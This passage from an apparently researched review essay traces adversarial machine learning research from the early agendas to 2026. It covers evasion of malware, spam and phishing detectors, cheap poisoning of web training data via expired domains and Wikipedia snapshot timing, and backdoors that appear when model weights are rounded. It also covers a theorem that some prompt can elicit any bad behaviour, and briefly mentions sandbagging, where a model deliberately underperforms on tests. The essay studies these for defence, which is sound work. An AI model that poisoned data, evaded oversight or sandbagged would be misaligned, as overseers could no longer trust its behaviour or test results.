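One of their experiments shows how much such a mistake can matter. They trained a well-known detector of malicious Android apps on 10,000 harmless apps from Google's store and 1,000 malicious ones from Chinese stores. It caught 96% of the malicious apps. When the malicious apps also came from Google's store, it caught only 85%. Accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, because most of the apps were harmless in both cases. The detector had partly learned to tell the stores apart, and one of its five strongest signs of a harmless app was the web address of Google's store. Anyone who knew this could probably have made a malicious app look safer to the detector by including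 that address.

A review like this can show that published success rates are too high, but not how many attacks get past the detectors that companies run, which may be better or worse than the published detectors.

### What attackers do

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) had better access to working systems, since some of them worked for Meta and security companies. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* describes how Facebook deals with spam. Anything a user does, such as posting a picture, has to pass through four layers. The first looks for scripts and bots, the second for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for unusual behaviour, such as acting faster than ordinary users do. Only the fourth examines the content, using the kind of neural network that researchers usually attack.

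A spammer who fails doesn't know which layer was responsible. Facebook may ban the account, remove the post, show a CAPTCHA or wait, and it may treat the same post differently at different times. In the theory of evasion, by contrast, the attacker sees a clear verdict on every test message. The bot detector also makes it hard to send thousands of test messages quickly. Apruzzese and colleagues, who include one of the system's operators, described a sensible design but gave no figure for how much spam gets through, so their account isn't evidence of how well the system works.

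Apruzzese and colleagues also looked for evasion in records from a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector examined hundreds of thousands of pages and marked 9,174 as uncertain, for a person to check. The researchers went through about 4,600 of these until they had found 100 that someone might have designed to fool the detector. The most common tricks were changing how the company's name was written (25 pages), blurring the logo (23) and cropping (20). Some pages had no company name. Phishers have used such tricks for decades, and none requires the mathematics in research papers. The researchers could not rule out that an attack program had produced a few of the pages, because such pages can look the same as those made by educated guessing.

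The method's larger limitation is that it misses the most successful attacks. These make the detector confident that a page is harmless, so the page would never have been among those the researchers searched. They found only the attacks that partly worked. To learn about the others, the company would have to check a random sample of the pages that the detector had passed. If analysts checked 3,000 of these and found no phishing, they could be about 95% sure that fewer than one in 1,000 passed pages was phishing. If the detector had passed 300,000 pages, nearly 300 could still be successful attacks.

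Public records have the same weakness, because they include an attack only if somebody noticed it and was willing to publish a report. Apruzzese and colleagues searched a database of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures and got two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning".

Their third case was a 2021 competition in which contestants altered ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams got every page past every detector. The winners sent 320 queries and the fourth-placed team 9,982. Measured by queries, as in the theory of evasion, the winners' attack took far less effort. But the fourth team had automated its queries and probably did little work by hand. The winners, two security professionals, took until the last of the 42 days, partly because they were waiting to see what others did. A lone contestant finished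 in 12 days with 608 queries. Query count is a poor measure of an attacker's effort when skilled labour is the main expense.

Most research has not examined deployed systems. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from the leading security conferences of 2019 to 2021. They found that 63% used images, only 5% dealt with malware, phishing or intrusion detection, and one in five tested a real system.

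### What practitioners notice

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, surveyed 139 people who worked with machine learning. Some had met evasion or poisoning at work, but ordinary security problems such as access control were more common and worried respondents more. Those who thought an attack irrelevant often said that the way they used their model made it infeasible. A later survey of 271 practitioners, *Towards More Practical Threat Models* (2023), partly supports this view. All six of the most studied kinds of attack could apply to systems in use, but researchers often assumed that attackers had information they seldom have in practice. Some of the indifference that researchers complain about may therefore be justified.

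Ignorance probably explains some of it as well. Grosse and colleagues recruited through their own contacts and through online groups, including one for users of a toolkit for testing models against attack. Several people declined to take part because they felt they didn't know enough. Even so, fewer than three in ten participants claimed any knowledge of attacks on learning. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) found that concern about such attacks was associated with a background in security but not with one in machine learning. It had only 12 respondents, so one or two different answers could have changed the result, and its text and table disagree about the effect of a background in privacy. But if the pattern is real, the people who build the models are the least likely to recognise an attack on one, and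 their reports of having seen none are weak evidence that none occurred.

The newest figure, from the 2026 SANS survey, is much higher, with 42% saying they had observed "adversarial attacks on AI models". That isn't enough to conclude that such attacks have become more common, because people who are looking for attacks find more of them, and Bromiley doesn't define the phrase. It might cover anything from a poisoned training set to an employee trying to make a chatbot swear. The survey's broader figure for attacks that used AI also combines confirmed cases with suspected ones.

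### Do explanations help?

Problem 9 is to produce explanations that help operators catch errors and attacks, and operators want them. Respondents to the SANS survey named transparency and trust in the AI's decisions as a difficulty more often than any other (40%). A year earlier, the most common difficulty was getting the tools to work with existing systems. Bushra Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed and interviewed security analysts for a 2022 study and heard similar wishes for alarms that come with an explanation and some context. Many of the "false" alarms that these analysts dealt with were technically correct but had a harmless cause that only someone who knew the organisation would recognise.

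Explanations have also helped researchers. Arp and colleagues found the problem with the Android detector by looking at which features carried the most weight. But they had plenty of time and were looking for faults in a model as a whole, whereas an analyst with a queue of alarms has to decide whether to believe each one.

The experiments on that kind of decision are less encouraging. In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people judge product reviews and answer law-school admission questions with advice from an AI system that was about as accurate as they were. The advice improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further, because people became more willing to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong. These were not security tasks, and experienced analysts may be harder to persuade, but analysts also face an opponent, which makes the result more worrying.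 In 2019 Amirata Ghorbani and colleagues showed that small changes to a picture could alter the explanation of a neural network's answer without changing the answer. An attacker who can do this to a security tool could make it give a convincing explanation for a wrong verdict.

A proper test would give working analysts a mix of right and wrong verdicts, with some of the wrong ones caused by deliberate attacks, and compare their decisions with and without explanations. Until such tests produce good results, the evidence that explanations are in demand remains much stronger than the evidence that they help.

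People supervise these systems mostly by checking their work. About two-thirds of respondents to the SANS survey said that an AI tool had misled their team at least once in the past year, and 9% said this had happened more than 20 times. One respondent described treating the AI as a "digital intern". Only 7% of those using AI let it run with very little oversight. To check whether it works, 52% review it periodically, 49% examine what went wrong after an incident, and 41% run it alongside their older systems.

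Running two systems in parallel is the most informative of these, because it gives a rough estimate of how many attacks both missed. Suppose the AI finds 80 attacks, the older system finds 50, and 40 are on both lists. The AI caught 40 of the older system's 50, or 80%. If it also caught 80% of all attacks, there were 100 in total. Together the two systems found 90, so about ten got past both. This estimate assumes that the systems fail independently. An intruder who logs in with a stolen password may fool both, in which case the number missed is higher.

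Few organisations make even this rough calculation. Only 25% of respondents track recall, the share of real threats that the AI catches, while 45% track how much time and money it saves. Bromiley points out that a tool can save a lot of work and still miss many attacks, and that a team measuring only the savings may not find out until a missed attack does damage.

### Processing the internet and vetting it

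Large companies have solved half of problem 10. They can run learned filters on everything their users send. Facebook, for example, does this in layers, running general checks before examining content in detail. Developers also train models on billions of web pages and pictures, but that doesn't establish whether anyone can vet so much data.

Feedback from users is the easiest data to tamper with. Kakkad and colleagues recall the chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in 2016, which learned from its conversations and was posting abuse within 24 hours because users had sent it abuse. Google has faced more organised attempts. Elie Bursztein, who led its anti-abuse research, wrote in 2018 that spammers had made at least four large-scale attempts in a few months to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting masses of spam as legitimate, a count that excludes any attempts Google missed. In their experiments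 on SpamBayes, the Berkeley researchers had assumed that attackers could not choose the labels of their messages, which is reasonable for an office but wrong for a service where anyone can open an account.

Tampering with data from the open web is also cheap. Large image collections are usually lists of web addresses, and whoever trains a model downloads the pictures later. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found in 2023 that some domain names on these lists had expired and were for sale. An attacker could have spent about $60 on them and controlled 0.01% of the pictures in either of two large collections. They described a similar attack on Wikipedia. Developers take its text from copies made at predictable times, so an attacker can make a false edit just before the next copy. The edit stays in that copy even if an editor removes it from the website minutes later.

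A partial remedy for expired domains is to publish a cryptographic fingerprint of every picture, so that anyone downloading the pictures can reject any that have changed. This also rejects pictures that their owners have only resized. A matching fingerprint shows that a picture is the one originally collected, but not that anybody looked at it. LAION-5B, a public list of more than five billion pictures, had been available for well over a year when David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported in December 2023 that it included more than 3,000 suspected images of child abuse. Its makers withdrew it and issued a cleaned version the following year. Nobody had planted those images to damage a model, but vetting should find material that is illegal to possess before almost anything else.

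False alarms matter less in vetting than in intrusion detection, because nobody has to investigate the rejected documents. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor. If a billion documents included that many poisoned ones, a filter that caught 99% of the poison and wrongly rejected 0.1% of the rest would throw away a million good documents and leave two or three bad ones. Most developers could accept that. Catching 99% is hard, though, because an attacker can write ordinary-looking text and test it against any public filter. Sommer and Paxson's point about finding things unlike those in the training data applies here too.

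There is little public evidence that anyone has successfully poisoned a large commercial model through the web. The most discussed suspected attempt is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites that publishes millions of articles a year. NewsGuard, which rates news sources, reported in 2025 that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in a third of its tests. Maxim Alyukov and colleagues, using different questions, found false claims in only about 5% of answers, and thought the chatbots mostly used such sites when better sources on a subject were scarce. Since many chatbots search the web before answering, a repeated claim doesn't show that the training data were poisoned, and a backdoor would be even harder to find.

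### The applications foreseen in 2012

Social media spam was the safest prediction among the six applications foreseen in the Schloss Dagstuhl manifesto. The defences that Apruzzese and colleagues describe at Facebook exist because spammers keep changing their pictures, accounts and behaviour to get past them.

Plagiarists have also learned to evade software. In 2021 Guillaume Cabanac, Cyril Labbé and Alexander Magazinov found scientific papers with phrases such as "counterfeit consciousness" where the writer plainly meant "artificial intelligence". Someone had probably run copied text through a program that replaces words with synonyms, so that plagiarism checkers would not match it to the original. But much of this checking compares strings of words and involves little machine learning.

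The evidence on authorship identification is still mostly experimental, perhaps because writers who successfully disguise their style go undetected, and so unreported. The most common version of the problem is now deciding whether a person or a language model wrote a text, which the 2012 list did not mention. Kalpesh Krishna and colleagues showed in 2023 that rewording machine-written text with another model cut one detector's success rate from 70% to under 5%.

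In the best-documented crime involving copyright enforcement, two men in the United States falsely claimed to own the rights to tens of thousands of songs and collected more than $20 million in royalties through YouTube's system for recognising copyrighted material. They did not alter the songs, and the system matched them correctly.

Criminals have bypassed face recognition in much the same way. Prosecutors in Shanghai said in 2021 that two people had bought photographs of strangers, animated them so that the faces nodded and blinked, and fed the videos to a tax office's identity check through a phone with a doctored camera. They used the resulting accounts to issue false invoices worth about 500 million yuan. The recognition software may have worked as designed, since the faces were the ones it was checking for. Training it to withstand small changes in brightness would not have prevented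 the fraud.

Sentiment analysis was tested within a year of the seminar, in April 2013, when hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured the president. The Dow Jones index fell about 140 points and recovered within minutes. Many observers blamed trading programs that read the news and sell when it is bad. Human traders saw the same message, however, and nobody has established how much of the selling was automatic.

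## What later researchers say about the early agenda

Someone who has worked on poisoning for fifteen years may know of failed defences that nobody published, or may be able to say that a question from 2006 was badly put. But experts also have a stake in how the early agenda is judged. Researchers who call a problem open often plan to work on it next, and people who wrote a list of problems have reason to believe they chose the right ones.

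The closing chapter of the 2019 book by Joseph and colleagues is best read as the last of the Berkeley lists. It can't serve as an outside check on the others, because all four authors had helped to write them. They credited the book with a taxonomy of attacks, practical attacks and defences, private learning algorithms and a more general theory of evasion, most of which the group had already published in some form. They listed open problems because research "has only begun to address the field's complex obstacles". They wrote that their defences significantly reduced the effect of attacks, though they had tested their main spam defence only against attacks that weren't designed to beat it.

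### The 2022 seminar

Schloss Dagstuhl held another seminar on the subject from 10 to 15 July 2022, organised by Battista Biggio, Nicholas Carlini, Pavel Laskov and Konrad Rieck. Dagstuhl's *Security of Machine Learning* lists 24 participants, of whom only five had attended in 2012: Biggio, Laskov, Rieck, Aikaterini Mitrokotsa and Nedim Šrndić. Nobody who wrote the Berkeley lists came. The 2022 seminar is therefore a better check on the early agenda than the 2019 book, although the organisers set its questions and three of the four had attended in 2012.

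*Security of Machine Learning*, the organisers' report by Biggio, Carlini and colleagues, states that "no comprehensive theory and design methodology is currently known" for the subject. The abstract containing this statement still refers to "the proposed seminar", so it was a reason for holding the meeting rather than a conclusion 24 people reached after a week of discussion. The statement also doesn't rule out good theories of particular parts, such as the bounds on poisoning an average.

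| Asked in 2022 | Asked by 2012? |
|---|---|
| Can anyone formalise "adversarial robustness", and what guarantees can theory give? | Yes, as the need for a security objective and provable guarantees |
| Can machine learning be secure in all settings? | Yes; the title of the 2006 paper was almost the same |
| Can defences be useful against the likeliest attackers? | Partly; the 2008 call asked how well special techniques work in practice |
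| Which attacks are most likely in practice, and how do existing ones fall short? | Hardly at all |
| Where else, besides images, will attacks appear? | In reverse; computer vision was then one of the new areas |
| How are attacks related to explanations, and can anyone trust an explanation? | Partly; explanations were then a remedy for distrust |

The organisers also suggested topics for working groups, including theoretical foundations, benchmarks, and what would make security staff accept machine learning. These closely resemble the topics in the 2012 programme, but the four groups that left summaries worked on different ones.

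In 2011, Huang and colleagues called retraining perhaps the least understood part of the subject, and one group later took it up. A malware detector that trains only on recent programs tends to stop detecting older ones, while one that keeps everything needs more and more storage and computing power. Ideally, a detector would learn from one batch at a time and end up the same as if it had trained on all the data at once. Existing methods were heuristics and mostly did not account for attackers. The group also warned that an update can raise average accuracy while missing programs the old version caught. For example, an update might catch 920 of 1,000 malicious programs where the old version caught 900, but miss 50 that the old version caught. An attacker who kept those 50 programs could then use them again.

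The group on explanations proposed six requirements. An explanation method should cover every input, give the same explanation each time, identify features the model relies on, allow for different features in harmless and malicious inputs, and find nothing of interest in a random model. Its explanations should also change about as much as the model's output does, so that an attack that changes the verdict also shows up in the explanation. Some popular methods fail the second requirement because they rely on random sampling. All six requirements concern the explanation itself, so a method could meet them all and still not help an analyst make better decisions, which is the goal of problem 9.

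Laskov, Carlini and three others agreed that the number of test messages would be a useful measure of an attacker's effort in most settings, and that other kinds of effort or expense were usually too hard to quantify. They noted that the right statistic depends on the attacker's goal. Someone who wants to upload one particular film cares how many tries that film will take, while someone who wants to post any nude picture can pick whichever gets through most easily. The average number of tries therefore overstates the difficulty for the second attacker.

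There is good reason to doubt the agreement on test messages. Two members of that group, David Freeman and Kevin Roundy, later that year co-wrote an account of the phishing competition in which the number of queries a team made poorly reflected how much work it had done.

The last group asked why research had so little effect on practice. Its members thought that researchers wrote too many papers about images and too few about areas such as finance, and tested mostly on old benchmarks. Experiments on a real system can cause legal trouble, and the owner may fix the flaw before the paper comes out. The group also argued that such papers bring little recognition, and gave four examples, none of which had reached 60 citations by July 2022. Four selected examples are weak evidence, but it is plausible that researchers have little incentive to study real systems.

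Dagstuhl lists two important papers among the seminar's results: a study of real attackers by Apruzzese and colleagues, and a study by Carlini and colleagues of how to poison web data cheaply. Both examine what attackers do or could afford to do, which was the newest part of the 2022 agenda and seems to have been the most productive.

### Did later researchers rediscover the early work?

Biggio and Roli complained in 2018 that researchers on deep networks had been "re-discovering well-known phenomena". They cited eleven papers that implicitly dated the field to 2014, the year Christian Szegedy and colleagues presented their work on imperceptible changes to images.

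Biggio and Roli had a good case. In September 2013 they, Laskov, Nelson and four others had presented a paper that used a classifier's gradients to find inputs that evade it, much as later attacks on deep networks did. Biggio and Roli say this paper was also the first to show that attacks designed against one learner can work against another. They also objected to later claims that an attacker could succeed with no substantial knowledge of the system. Anyone attacking an image classifier knows that its inputs are pixels and roughly what pictures it was trained on. Barreno and colleagues had made a similar point about spam filters in 2006.

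The term "targeted" had also come to have two meanings. In the 2006 scheme, a targeted attack is aimed at a particular message or user. Biggio and Roli pointed to a later paper that used the term for an attack that produces a particular wrong answer, such as "dog" for a picture of a cat.

Both men had attended the 2012 seminar, and some of the neglected work was their own. Their opponents' best reply is that deep networks posed a different problem. Nobody was surprised that spammers could add words to a message to beat a filter that sums word weights. Szegedy and colleagues' result was surprising because networks that recognised new photographs well could fail after a change that no person would notice. This raised the question of what the networks had learned, which would be worth asking even if there were no attackers.

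Small changes were also useful to study for their own sake, a view that Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) include in *Position* among the objections to their own argument. Researchers knew that small changes were a simplified stand-in for real attacks, but the problem was precise, and hard enough to drive progress. Security also requires robustness to small changes, because a classifier that fails after an invisible change can't be safe from an attacker who may make larger ones. Adversarial training, randomised smoothing and RobustBench all depended on having a natural measure of distance between images, and nobody had an equally natural one for e-mails.

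In his AISec keynote, *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, Papernot (2018) observed that early researchers had considered the resources an attacker needs, but most recent researchers had not. He thought this was probably because of the popularity of image classifiers, whose inputs anyone can alter almost instantly. Rewriting malware so that it still works takes more effort. The topic was back on the agenda at Dagstuhl by 2022.

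Reference lists give mixed evidence of whether later researchers knew the early papers. Papernot cited Lowd and Meek on attackers' costs. Rando and colleagues cite the 2006 paper by Barreno and colleagues and the 2011 paper by Huang and colleagues, and credit Biggio's 2013 paper alongside Szegedy's. The 2025 survey from NIST, the US standards agency, has more than 430 references, including several by Biggio from 2011 to 2013, but none with Barreno as first author, so it omits the 2006 paper, the 2008 list of open problems and the 2010 paper in the special issue.

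A missing citation doesn't prove that nobody had read the work. The 2022 group on attackers' costs asked whether theory could give a minimum number of queries for an attack. Its summary doesn't mention that Nelson and colleagues had proved one for filters with convex regions, although Laskov, who had worked closely with Nelson, was in the group. Citations are also weak evidence of careful reading, since people cite papers they have only skimmed.

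Biggio and Roli seem to be right about the attacks and about the need to test against an adaptive attacker. But wider reading of the early papers would not have made the later defences work, because those papers contained good warnings but very few effective defences.

### NIST's assessment

The NIST survey *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is probably the most independent assessment, because none of its six authors wrote any of the early lists, though one of them, Hyrum Anderson, attended the 2022 seminar. The survey still sorts attacks by whether they violate integrity, availability or privacy, as Huang and colleagues did in 2011. These are standard ideas in computer security, so the resemblance doesn't prove influence. The survey adds a category for misuse, in which someone gets a generative model to do what its developer forbids, and one for attacks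 through the supply chain.

Later researchers call it a persistent challenge that many defences have support from experiments but no provable guarantee. They also cite two theorems about limits. According to the first, no detector built from a model can stop every forbidden output, partly because a user can ask for an answer in code or in pieces that are harmless separately.

The second, by Yotam Wolf and colleagues, says that if a model has any chance of behaving badly, some prompt will bring the behaviour out. The proof treats the model as a mixture of a well-behaved writer and a badly behaved one. Suppose the bad writer has a weight of 0.1%, and the attacker's prompt consists of sentences that are each twice as likely to come from the bad writer. Every sentence doubles the odds:

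odds after n sentences = (0.001/0.999) × 2^n

After ten sentences the odds are about even, and after twenty they are about 1,000 to one. Training that makes bad behaviour rarer therefore only makes the necessary prompt longer. The theorem depends on the mixture describing the model fairly. It doesn't cover how hard the prompt is to find, or the effect of a separate program that limits what the model's output can do.

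Vassilev and colleagues concluded that testing is still worthwhile because it can make an attack too much trouble for most attackers, but that organisations may need other protection when a failure would be serious. This is consistent with the record of broken defences. Their approach manages the risk from problem 6 without solving the problem.

The survey includes problems that the early researchers hardly considered, because they mostly assumed that whoever used a learner had also trained it. Many organisations now download a finished model, and they can't inspect its weights for a backdoor as they might inspect open-source software. Testing the model may also miss the backdoor. A model often needs its weights rounded to fewer digits to run on a phone, and researchers have built models that appear harmless until their weights are rounded.

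### "Not making any progress"

Rando and colleagues are more pessimistic. They argue that the problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate since researchers turned to language models. The ICML 2026 version of their paper is titled *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. They are more careful in the text, where they warn that another decade of work "may be failing to produce meaningful progress" and concede that models may have become safer against typical attacks, though hardly at all against the worst ones.

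Their main argument is that attacks on language models lack the natural limit that attacks on image classifiers have. Someone attacking an image classifier must keep the picture recognisably the same, because replacing a cat with a dog also changes the right answer. Requiring a small distance between the original and altered pictures is a reasonable way to express that limit. But a language model should never give instructions for a bomb, whatever the user types, so the attacker can use any possible prompt.

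In the game discussed in 2012, a defender prepares for the worst attack in a set A, but nobody can write down a useful A. This undermines the approach behind most certificates. An attack's success is also hard to define. Even people have trouble judging whether a model's bomb instructions would work, and a model that only repeats harmful text the user supplied adds no new information.

Rando and colleagues list seven such difficulties and judge which of them affect six areas of research. Poisoning, the oldest of the six, is the only one they judge to be affected by all seven. Developers now train a model in several stages, each open to different attacks, and a later stage can overwrite the effects of poisoned data from an earlier one. Comparing a poisoned model with a clean one requires training both, which costs millions of dollars for the largest models. Experiments by Souly and colleagues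 have weakened that objection somewhat, but commercial models can be far larger than the ones they tested.

Privacy researchers used to ask whether a particular record was in the training data. With language models, it is no longer clear what counts as one record. A model may be able to summarize the plot of a Harry Potter novel from reviews and encyclopedia articles without having trained on the book. Differential privacy protects single records, so applying it to language models requires defining what a record is.

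Evaluation can also be circular when one language model judges another's answers. If a defence filters answers with a model similar to the judge, it will block almost everything the judge would have marked as harmful and score nearly perfectly, even though both models miss the same harmful answers.

Rando and colleagues consider the objection that the problems only look harder because researchers have stopped simplifying them. Researchers could study jailbreaks of a fixed length, as they once studied small changes to images. Rando and colleagues partly agree. They want researchers to state whether a paper is meant to expose a real weakness or advance scientific understanding, and they recommend narrow, well-defined problems for the second purpose. But the 2022 working group blamed narrow benchmarks for the field's lack of influence on practice. Researchers need some reason to think that solving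 a narrow problem will help with the real one, and work on small image changes has produced methods more readily than it has produced protection against attacks.

This pessimism comes from a small circle, as the early agenda did. Carlini co-organised the 2022 seminar, and he and Florian Tramèr, another author of the position paper, also worked on many of the attacks that broke published defences. In 2019 Carlini, Athalye and colleagues had already written in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that most papers proposing defences "are quickly shown to be incorrect", and they blamed much of this on the difficulty of testing. Few people know the failures better than these researchers, but they have spent less of their careers on designs that limit the damage after a model fails, where the outlook may be better. Rando and Carlini work for Anthropic, which sells language models and has little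 to gain commercially from the claim that nobody can secure them, and this makes the claim somewhat more credible.

### AISec in 2026

AISec's balance of topics has changed greatly since its first five years. The programme in *19th ACM Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security* (2026), for a meeting in The Hague on 15 November, lists 15 papers on AI for security and privacy and 24 on the security and privacy of AI. From 2008 to 2012, only three of 49 accepted papers were plainly about learners under attack. The comparison is rough because the new category includes privacy, but adding every early paper on privacy and usability would raise the old figure only to ten.

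The call for papers still lists spam, intrusion detection, robust statistics and differential privacy, and invites papers on open problems. For the first time, it has a separate category for benchmark papers, which must include a working link to the benchmark. The organisers evidently think problem 7 needs more work.

A list of AI safety topics departs further from the early agenda by including some in which the learner is the adversary. The early researchers pictured the adversary as a person trying to defeat a learner. The list includes "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, and the containment of autonomous agents.

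One of the two prize-winning papers uses prompt injection as a defence against criminals who break into computers with a language model. The owner of a computer can plant text that misleads the model. The *18th ACM Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security* (AISec, 2025) had already had a keynote on securing agents.

In the abstract for his 2026 keynote, Boris Köpf of Microsoft writes that most defences for agents either offer no strong assurance or depend on people approving important actions, which defeats the purpose of an autonomous agent. To provide guarantees without an operator's approval at every important step, he proposes labelling data by how secret and how trustworthy they are, and having ordinary software enforce rules about where they may go, much as CaMeL does. Participants in 2012, by contrast, wanted to involve human operators more.
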